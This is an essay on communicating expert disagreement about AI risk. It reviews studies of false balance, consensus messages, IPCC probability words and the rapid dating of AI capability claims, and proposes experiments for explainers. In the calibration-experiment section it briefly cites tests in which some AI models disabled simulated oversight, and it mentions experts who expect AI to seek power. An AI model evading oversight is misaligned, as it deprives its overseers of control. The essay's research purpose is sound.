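Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion*, gave readers nearly all the information they needed to avoid being misled. In one experiment, 402 American adults each saw one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of leading economists on a panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Two of the statements had wide support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

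About half the participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. They knew how Koehler had picked the comments, and the percentages were on the same screen. Even so, they perceived less agreement on the widely supported statements than people who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made very little difference on the split statements.

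Koehler also ran three experiments with nearly 800 people, who estimated a film's overall score from a count of its good, mixed and bad reviews. Some read extracts from the best and worst reviews as well. These readers distinguished good films from mediocre ones less sharply, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) The effect was largest when participants had to rate each extract, which made them pay attention to it. In that experiment, people who read extracts gave the good films an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 89 from people who didn't, and both groups gave the mediocre films about 54.

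Editors who quote moderate views instead of extreme ones to avoid exaggerating a split can end up hiding it. Some participants read two middling reviews instead of the best and worst, and they saw more agreement among the critics than participants who were shown only the count.

Koehler suggests several reasons. People may forget that a writer included an unusual view because it was unusual. They may divide opinion into two sides and move towards the middle, or the conflict itself may make them less sure of everything. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

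In *When Fairness Is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2022) found a more encouraging result in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when it appeared beside a mainstream view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But this effect disappeared when participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most experts stand, and some of their estimates improved.

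This result is compatible with Koehler's, even though his readers had exact percentages and still misjudged the agreement. He compared people who saw percentages and comments with people who saw only percentages. A statement about the balance of opinion can correct most of the distortion the comments cause and still leave readers' judgments slightly less accurate than if they had never seen the comments. Putting the numbers last may not be what helped, since their position made no significant difference to perceived agreement in Koehler's experiment.

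### What a consensus figure changes

Other researchers have tested the opposite approach, telling readers that experts agree. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading one such message raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but moved their own beliefs towards the scientific facts by only 0.12.

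If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message scored higher than 71% of the comparison group on perceived agreement, but higher than only 55% on belief. Both effects may be somewhat smaller, since experiments with plans registered in advance found effect sizes of 0.36 for perceived agreement and 0.08 for belief.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, found the same pattern among 10,527 people. Before reading anything, participants thought on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change was happening. A message giving the true figure of 97% had these effects compared with a control message:

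| What the researchers measured | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The researchers found weak evidence against any effect on support for action. Adding that 88% of scientists consider climate change a crisis didn't increase worry or support either. More than two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, so they weren't typical of their populations, but the message raised perceived agreement in all 27 countries.

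*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalysed data from this project and from 6,301 Americans, and concluded that the messages correct misperceptions, rather than just prompting people to type back the "97%" they have read. But correcting these misperceptions may not change anything else. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link*, messages about vaccines raised perceived agreement by around ten percentage points, but the researchers found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

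Consensus messages therefore improve people's understanding of what experts think far more than they change people's own beliefs. That may disappoint climate campaigners, but it could be good for AI risk, because a newcomer can learn what researchers think without adopting a forecast that may be wrong. Newcomers to AI might be more easily persuaded, however, since the climate message had more effect on people who hadn't heard it before.

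### Disagreement, ranges and known gaps

Readers react differently to different kinds of scientific uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and separated disagreement among experts from numerical ranges and known gaps in knowledge. Disagreement never had a positive effect and often had a negative one. Ranges and probabilities never had a negative effect, while statements about gaps had mixed results. Many of the samples were very small.

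The reviewers called an effect "negative" when people believed a message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. They left out experiments that tested whether people understood a message correctly. Their review shows that disagreement makes a message less persuasive, which is to be expected when an expert has just said the message might be wrong. This is a weaker case for keeping disagreement out of explainers than it first seems.

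*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) estimates the size of these effects from 71 studies with 62,895 participants.

| What the message mentions | Perceived uncertainty | Credibility | Attitude to the message or its subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among experts or findings | 0.41 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 |
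| Gaps and limits in knowledge | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Ranges, probabilities and measurement error | 0.13 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |

Readers notice disagreement more than other kinds of uncertainty, but it has little effect on their attitudes and no clear effect on credibility. Ranges look slightly worse here than in Gustafson and Rice's review, though the −0.15 figure comes from only three results.

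Dries, Schneider and colleagues combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (2026) and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust. Individually, 23 of the studies showed no effect. Most used invented situations without a real communicator, so they are weaker evidence of how readers treat a source they already know. Still, editors who leave out uncertainty because they fear losing readers' trust have little evidence for that fear.

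Admitting uncertainty may even protect trust when a page about AI later has to be revised. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people a fictitious statement from a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When the findings later changed, the authority's perceived trustworthiness suffered less if it had been open about the uncertainty from the start.

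### Experiments on AI itself

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that showed people conflicting expert views on AI risk and tested what they learned, though a few studies come close.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people read that scientists agreed about beneficial uses of AI. The messages increased perceived agreement, which led to more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. Consensus messages therefore seem able to change people's views on an AI topic, but the participants read about agreement on benefits, not a dispute over danger.

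Gilardi and colleagues (2025) found in *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* that warnings of catastrophe don't make people less concerned about present problems. This is useful evidence in the argument between AlgorithmWatch and AISafety.info, but the participants weren't comparing experts who contradicted each other. Field tested how arguments about AI safety changed AI experts' views, but experts are unlikely to react as newcomers do.

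The Harvard study did cover a public event about the risk itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event. This comparison can't show which part of the event changed their minds, and an audience whose average estimate starts at about 50% isn't typical of newcomers.

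### What carries over to AI risk

In most of the experiments on climate change and vaccines, readers do "better" when they move towards the experts' view, because the experts are almost certainly right. Nobody knows the right answer on loss of control over AI, and the experts disagree, so readers have no single expert position to move towards.

Results about belief therefore apply poorly to AI risk. Gustafson and Rice count it as a negative effect when disagreement makes people believe a claim less. But a newcomer who arrives certain that AI will kill everyone, or certain that it can't, would be right to become less sure. Similarly, the 0.41 increase in perceived uncertainty could be warranted for AI, even though it would be a mistake for vaccine safety.

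Results about how accurately people judge expert opinion apply to AI much better, because measuring that accuracy requires only a record of what experts think. Koehler compared perceived agreement with the panel's actual answers, so it didn't matter whether the economists were right about carbon taxes. Surveys provide a similar record for AI, although it depends on who is included.

His statements on which experts were split are probably the closest match to the dispute over loss of control. Opposing comments barely changed perceived agreement on the minimum wage, so an editor who quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun side by side may do little harm. But AI researchers aren't equally divided on every question. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks are overstated, so one comment from each side would be roughly fair on that question. But 77% thought technical researchers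 should be concerned about those risks, so giving each side one comment on that question would create false balance.

Disagreement about probabilities causes another difficulty, which didn't arise with the economists because they only had to agree or disagree. In the earlier example of ten researchers, one put the chance of extinction at 0% and another at 80%. If a writer quotes only those two and a reader settles halfway between them, the reader will think 40% is a typical view, though nobody else gave more than 25%. A reader who decides that nobody knows might settle on 50%, which sounds neutral but is even higher.

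Reporting the spread of expert opinion helps newcomers judge, and writers can do it without knowing who is right. "Six of the ten said 5% or less, and four said at least 10%" remains true of the researchers whatever happens to humanity. Koehler's results suggest that the numbers won't fully cancel the effect of vivid quotations, so writers still need to use quotations carefully. It is also unclear how readers will react to the spread, because it looks like a numerical range, which people generally accept well, but also reports disagreement, which they accept less well. Experiments on measurement error can't settle which reaction will be stronger.

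Explaining why experts differ also makes sense when no one knows which expert is right. A newcomer who learns that one researcher expects AI systems to seek power and another expects companies to keep control can look for evidence on each point. Gustafson and Rice describe two studies that support this practice indirectly. In one, on earthquake forecasts, people trusted scientists more when the scientists explained the limits of a risk estimate. In the other, people who saw science as a continuing debate reacted better to uncertainty about the climate than people who expected absolute truths. Neither study tested an explanation of why experts disagree, so the case for this practice still rests mainly on argument.

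On its own, a phrase such as Wikipedia's "remain debated" shows newcomers that a dispute exists but gives them no way to judge its size or causes.

A single consensus figure can summarize expert opinion on climate change, but not on AI risk. The 97% figure for climate scientists is the share who accept a claim, while the 5% figure for machine-learning researchers is the median of many different probability estimates. A newcomer could easily read it as "5% of experts are worried". An editor who asked other people could also have reported 0.4%, 3% or 30%.

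This is more worrying because consensus messages are persuasive. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reports an experiment in which people read that either 97% or 63% of climate scientists agreed, and changes in perceived agreement shifted their beliefs. If readers accept whatever figure they see, a misleading one could leave them confident of an agreement that doesn't exist. A consensus figure still suits narrower claims that most experts accept, as long as the editor says who answered the survey and when.

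Americans also trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, mainly because they worry about unintended consequences, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. This could weaken any message about what AI researchers think. But the climate message worked at least as well on people with little trust in climate scientists, probably because they had more to correct. By contrast, in a study that Gustafson and Rice review, people with little trust in scientists supported environmental policy less when they read that more experts agreed, perhaps because they suspected collusion.

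### An experiment for AI explainers

Researchers could settle much of this with one large experiment. Adults who know little about AI risk would all read the same short introduction to two claims. Experts should be split on one claim, such as whether people are likely to lose control of AI, and mostly agree on the other. The researchers would choose the claims from a new survey of experts, because old results may no longer describe current opinion.

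The introduction would either include or omit each of three elements: a comment from an expert on each side, the full spread of expert opinion, and an explanation of why experts differ. That makes eight versions, and the one with none of these elements would be the control. A ninth version would give a single median for the disputed claim and the percentage who agree with the other claim. Text of similar length on a neutral topic, such as the history of computing, would replace any omitted element, so that nobody learns less simply because they read less.

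A worried researcher and a sceptical one should both approve the texts, and each should choose the comments for their own side. Several pairs of comments would be better than one, because a single unusually good or bad comment could decide the result.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

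People per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

If 400 people read each of the eight versions, 1,600 would see any given element and 1,600 would not, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.1. Testing whether the spread cancels the harm from opposing comments is harder because it requires comparing two effects. With the same 3,200 people, the study could detect a difference of about 0.2. Adding the single-figure version would require another 400 people, and comparing it with the spread alone could also detect a difference of about 0.2.

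Afterwards, participants would divide 100 experts among bands of probability. Their score would be the number of experts they put in the wrong place, as in this invented example:

| Estimate of the risk | Experts in the survey | A reader's guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 1% to under 10% | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| 10% to 50% | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Over 50% | 10 | 30 | 20 |

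The differences add up to 70. Each misplaced expert is counted twice, as missing from one band and extra in another, so the reader has misplaced 35 experts. The text and the question must refer to the same group of experts, since the correct answer for specialists would differ from the one for superforecasters.

Readers would also sort ten claims about AI into those that most experts accept, those that most reject and those on which experts are split. This would test the main fear about showing dissent, which is that it makes people think nothing is known. Readers who reacted that way would put nearly every claim in the split category, including those with wide agreement, while readers who were informed by the dissent would put only the disputed claims there.

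To measure calibration, researchers could ask participants how confident they are in 20 statements, ten of which can be checked immediately and ten within a year. The first ten might include the claim that some AI models have disabled simulated oversight in tests, and the second ten a prediction that METR will report a particular result by a certain date. Brier scores would show whether a version made people more accurate or only more or less confident. Repeating all the questions after a month would show what participants had remembered.

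The researchers should publish in advance what each result would mean. Showing disagreement would count as helpful if readers judged more accurately where experts stand and still recognised which claims are widely agreed. If paired opposing quotations made readers worse at this, but the spread of expert views and the reasons behind it made them better, editors should drop the quotations and keep the rest. If every version that mentioned disagreement made readers treat agreed claims as disputed, the critics would be right, and editors would have to show disagreement much more sparingly.

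Paid participants read to the end because they want the money, so the experiment can't show whether disagreement makes ordinary newcomers leave. To find that out, the team behind an explainer such as AISafety.info could randomly show visitors different versions of a page and record how many finish it and how many open a source from each side.

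## Do words such as "likely" tell readers what experts think?

Most explainers describe the spread of expert opinion in words rather than numbers. AISafety.info's writers say that human-level AI will "likely" arrive in the reader's lifetime, and Bengio's panel reports that some experts find loss of control "implausible". Words are quick to read, and writers who disagree about a number can often agree on a word. But a newcomer may take "unlikely" to mean 30% when the writer meant 1%.

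Climate scientists have worked on this problem for more than 20 years, because authors from many fields have to describe uncertain findings in the same IPCC report.

### The IPCC's two scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give authors two scales. Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood describes how probable an event or outcome is, and each term has an official range:

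| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence in an estimate depends on the strength of the evidence behind it, not on how high the estimated probability is. Someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because the evidence about coins is strong. They should have much less confidence in a guess of one in three about Lohn's die, which has three hidden sides.

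For most findings, authors use one scale or the other, depending on how much scientists know. If scientists barely understand a process or can't measure it, authors report only the evidence and agreement, as in "limited evidence, low agreement". If scientists know the direction of a change or its rough size, authors add a level of confidence where they can. Authors use likelihood when they can estimate a probability from data, models or expert judgement, and they should normally have high confidence in that estimate. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range such as 90–95% to words when authors know enough to give one. Authors must not write "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

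By these rules, AISafety.info's "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%, but a median date implies only a 50% chance.

The official ranges are also very wide, and the uncertainty compounds in arguments with several steps. Suppose someone rates each of the three premises in AI Impacts' argument as "likely", assuming that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 29% (0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66) to 100%, so readers can't tell from the words alone whether the conclusion is likely or unlikely.

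### What readers think the words mean

Official definitions help only if readers follow them. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they might have meant.

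One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the official table at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the official one.

| Term | Official range | Median estimate, no range beside the word | Median estimate, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
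| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, readers took the more extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Three of the six sentences with a form of "unlikely" also contained "not", which made them confusing, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

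This tendency to read probability words as closer to 50% matters for AI risk because many of the estimates are low. The median machine-learning researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If an editor accurately called that "very unlikely", a typical reader might think the chance was one in three.

The official table helped only a little. Participants' own ranges for the four terms fell entirely within the official ranges 14% of the time when they could open the table and 6% of the time when they couldn't. Defining "likely" in a glossary may therefore make little difference to newcomers, even if they look it up.

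Printing the range beside the word worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The gain is worth a few extra characters, although many people still gave an answer that contradicted the numbers in front of them. Some may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of what they thought the authors meant.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Everyone read eight IPCC sentences, some with the official table defining the probability terms and others with a numerical range beside each term. In all 25 samples, people thought the probabilities were closer to 50% than the IPCC authors had intended. Putting ranges beside the terms brought people's estimates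 closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart.

The ranges also led readers of different languages to interpret the words more similarly, which is useful for an explainer with readers in many countries. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's meanings much more than British readers' did.

The IPCC's definitions may be part of the problem. Budescu argues that its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much too narrow and extreme for ordinary usage. He and his colleagues worked out new ranges from American answers and tested them on the British and Australian ones. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most answers still didn't fit, so better definitions can't replace printed numbers.

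IPCC authors disagreed about what to do with the 2014 results, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider them carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change the existing terms, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had raised a "serious objection". But people who misunderstand a word usually don't realize they have, so they have no reason to object.

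### Do experts use the words consistently?

A printed range can correct a reader's misunderstanding only if the writers meant that range. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who were writing IPCC reports about what range of probabilities each phrase conveyed.

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
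| Likely, with high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, with medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, with high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, with medium confidence | 20% |

Even the experts often misread their own organisation's terms. When confidence fell from high to medium, they moved their ranges towards 50%, as if "medium confidence" made a likely event less likely. Authors are supposed to have allowed for weak evidence already when they chose the word "likely", so a reader who adjusts the range again allows for it twice. The mistake is understandable, because weak evidence is a reason to be less sure.

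*Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* describes persistent confusion among authors and readers about how the confidence and likelihood scales relate. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. Janzwood also interviewed authors, and Kause and colleagues report that some treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate.

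Experts' habits may also depend on their field. In Kause's survey, 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. One respondent asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" It is similarly hard to put a probability on broad views of AI, which some experts see as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. A probability can summarise what each side expects without explaining why they see the technology so differently.

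A panel on AI risk would include computer scientists, economists and lawyers, so it could expect similar trouble. If it adopted the IPCC's vocabulary without training its writers, the vocabulary might only make their wording look more consistent than it is.

### Do numbers cost trust?

Editors may avoid numerical ranges for fear of losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

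Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust, but people didn't seem to notice that the word signalled any uncertainty.

The researchers then ran an experiment on the BBC News website. Some of the 1,531 readers who took part read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the figure less certain than readers who saw only 3.9% did, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

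These results favour numbers over vague words, but they concern measurements of the past and present and may not apply to forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who read a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less general trust in scientists than people who read a single number. Ranges for AI catastrophe are also far wider than 3.7% to 4.1%. A reader who learns that estimates run from under 1% to over 90% could reasonably trust any single estimate less.

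### One sentence written three ways

In their 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that it is "plausible" that AI progress to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. They don't define the word or give a probability range for it in the summary or the introduction. The same is true of "likely", as in their claim that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks".

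Their sentence about progress covers almost everything that could happen, so hardly any event could prove it wrong. It also can't be given a Brier score, because it doesn't state a probability. They probably wrote it to warn policymakers not to plan for a single future, and it serves that purpose.

The forecasts of very rapid progress that the writers cite elsewhere make it possible to rewrite the last part of the sentence:

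- Word only: "It is plausible that AI progress will accelerate dramatically by 2030."
- Word with range: "In the next few years, AI is unlikely (0–33%) to advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024."
- Spread of estimates: "How likely is AI, in the next few years, to advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024? The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters."

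A newcomer can conclude from the first version only that the writers don't rule out a dramatic acceleration. One reader might think of a 5% chance and another of 60%, and they might also imagine different events, because "dramatically" isn't defined either. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining an event as precisely as possible before giving its probability, as the other two versions do.

From the second version, readers learn that the chance is less than one in three, but not whose judgement this is or whether anyone disagrees. The choice of word is also partly arbitrary, because the superforecasters' 8% counts as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and the AI experts' 20% as "unlikely". Budescu and colleagues favour narrower ranges where the evidence allows them, so an editor could write "unlikely (8–20%)". But those numbers are the medians of two groups. About half the AI experts presumably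 gave more than 20%, so readers would be wrong to take it as the upper limit of expert opinion.

Readers learn more from the third version, which shows that a typical member of either group doesn't expect such rapid progress, but that the AI experts think it considerably more likely than the other group does. It doesn't show how far individuals differ within each group, because Bengio and colleagues report only the medians. The figures come from a pilot study and date from 2025 or earlier, so an editor should print the date too.

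With one more sentence, readers would know what might change the forecast and could watch for it. According to Bengio and colleagues, forecasters raised their estimates to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month. These were presumably the superforecasters, since the AI experts' median was already 20%.

### The case against numbers

One objection to numbers is that "20%" sounds like a measurement when it may be little more than a guess. Budescu, who wants the IPCC to print more numbers, accepts that most people avoid exact numbers because they suggest false precision. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using estimates of existential risk in policy for a similar reason.

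The IPCC's rules partly support these critics. Experts disagree about loss of control, nobody has observed a catastrophic case, and researchers understand the process poorly. An author who followed Mastrandrea and colleagues would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" without assigning a probability or a level of confidence. That wording is honest and shows newcomers why nobody can be sure, but it doesn't show whether the experts are arguing about a risk of 0.1% or 50%. Some readers may also take "limited evidence" to mean that the danger is small.

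An editor can avoid much of the false precision by making clear that the number describes opinion. Instead of "The chance of extinction is 3%", a prediction nobody can support well, the editor can write "The median expert in a 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance", which anyone can check. Readers may still remember only the 3%.

Ranges can also hide a split between two camps. Suppose five experts say 5% and five say 45%, while in another group of ten, the estimates are evenly spaced from 5% to 45%. An editor could describe both groups as "5–45%", and both have an average of 25%. But nobody in the first group holds a view near 25%, so readers who take the middle of the range as the experts' view will misunderstand the dispute.

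A word such as "unlikely" can hide a wide split between experts. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, and both estimates count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Budescu and colleagues point out that verbal terms let authors bridge their disagreements. This helps a panel finish its report, but it gives readers a less accurate picture of expert opinion if the disagreement is what they most need to know about.

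Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. A reader might therefore take "unlikely" to mean a different probability for human extinction than for a delayed product.

### Testing the writers and the readers

The easiest test would be for each writer and adviser on Bengio's team to write down privately, before the next edition, the probability they associate with every "plausible" and "likely" in the draft. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend something similar before group discussions, because members of a group tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. If the numbers for a word were close together, the team could print them as a range. If they ran from 2% to 60%, the team should describe the disagreement, because readers couldn't see it from the word alone.

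Researchers could then test the three kinds of sentence on newcomers. They would need one question on which experts' estimates cluster and another on which experts split into camps, with the same overall range for both. After reading one version, participants would guess how many experts out of 100 gave estimates in each probability band.

If the word with a range worked as well as the full spread on both questions, editors should use it, because it is shorter. If readers who saw the range assumed that most experts were in the middle even when none were, editors should use ranges only for questions on which experts broadly agree and print the full spread for the rest. Words alone would be good enough only if readers who saw them guessed as accurately as the other readers, which the climate experiments make doubtful.

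The same experiment could test the worry about false precision. Researchers would ask participants how much they expect the experts' estimates to change over the next year and how well they think the experts understand the risk. If people who read "20%" expected less change or assumed better understanding than people who read "plausible", the critics would be right about how numbers affect readers. Researchers could then check whether a short note such as "these are personal judgements, not measurements" removes the effect.

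## How quickly do explainers fall out of date?

Even a carefully worded figure may be wrong by the time a newcomer reads it. Editors who revise constantly can keep the facts current, but they may publish changes that no reviewer has seen, or alter what they treat as standard without telling anyone. Reviewers check annual editions thoroughly, but the text then stays the same until the next edition while the technology changes.

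### How each format changes

Each full edition of the International AI Safety Report goes through two rounds of review. In the First Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, Bengio conceded that a single yearly publication can't keep pace with a field that can change significantly within months, and sometimes weeks. That update came about nine months after the January 2025 edition. The second update followed on 25 November, and the next full edition in February 2026.

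Shorter updates can still involve outsiders. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) names Australia's member of the expert panel and four other Australian contributors. The department marks this page as updated in June 2026, but the page still describes the November text as the second of two updates since January 2025. A reader can't tell what the department changed in June, or whether anyone checked that description.

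Panels also tend to publish when diplomats are meeting. The UK's minister for AI looked forward to showing the February edition at a summit in India. The United Nations panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A summit gives writers a firm deadline and politicians a reason to read the result, but a surprising discovery won't bring the date forward. Newcomers who want the latest panel report also need to know that there are now two panels, because the UN report, from a panel Bengio also co-chairs, is newer than his February edition and broader, with sections on human rights, culture and child safety.

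Textbooks change more slowly, and much of their content doesn't need frequent updates. The AISES website offers Hendrycks's textbook in print, as a download and as online chapters. The chapters on safety engineering and game theory will probably still be useful in 2030, but the section on the speed of AI development will become outdated much sooner. The book's home page lists no edition dates, so readers can't quickly check whether the printed and online texts match.

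AISafety.info's editors and Wikipedia's volunteers can correct a mistake the day someone reports it, but mistakes can still go uncorrected. In late 2026, Wikipedia's article on existential risk included a remark Oren Etzioni had made that September, but it also misreported a 2023 survey. A recent addition can lead readers to assume that someone has also checked the older text around it.

### One claim, ten months later

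In a February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Their evidence ran to December 2025. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox, one of the report's core writers, calls METR's chart of AI progress a key reference for the report.

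METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation makes the chart. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the "80% time horizon" is the length at which it crosses 80%. Both measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not how long the AI works on it.

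The required success rate makes an enormous difference. In August 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on LessWrong. If the curve has METR's usual shape, those two numbers determine the rest of it:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^b)

Here b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is about 0.81, GPT-5 has an 80% chance of success on a 25-minute task. By the same formula, it would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. The tasks GPT-5 can do "reliably" could therefore be 25 minutes long or four, depending on the success rate a reader has in mind. Bengio and colleagues' half hour fits the 80% horizon.

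The measurements then rose quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how her forecast for the whole year went out of date in weeks. In mid-January, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, she predicted that it would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and her forecast already seemed much too cautious.

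Later figures depend heavily on the method. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's terms, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam then compares this with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

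| Date | Source and system | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | tdo, reporting METR's result for GPT-5 | 25 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, on leading agents | About half an hour ("reliably") | – |
| March 2026 | Cotra, on Claude Opus 4.6 | – | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | METR, on a preview of Mythos | Just over 3 hours | – |
| September 2026 | Naam, estimate for the best models | 26.7 hours | – |
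| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI's own work, from Naam's ratio | About 12 minutes | – |
| Autumn 2026 | Google's own work, from Naam's ratio | About 9 minutes | – |

The February claim was too low by a factor of six on METR's measure within about three months of publication, and by a factor of more than 50 on Naam's estimate for September. But half an hour would still be too high for everyday work inside two leading AI companies.

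These results conflict less than they seem to. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can mark them, whereas real work depends on context and on other people. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Part of Naam's gap comes from comparing the best models with the ones in the companies' data. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which is still a very large gap.

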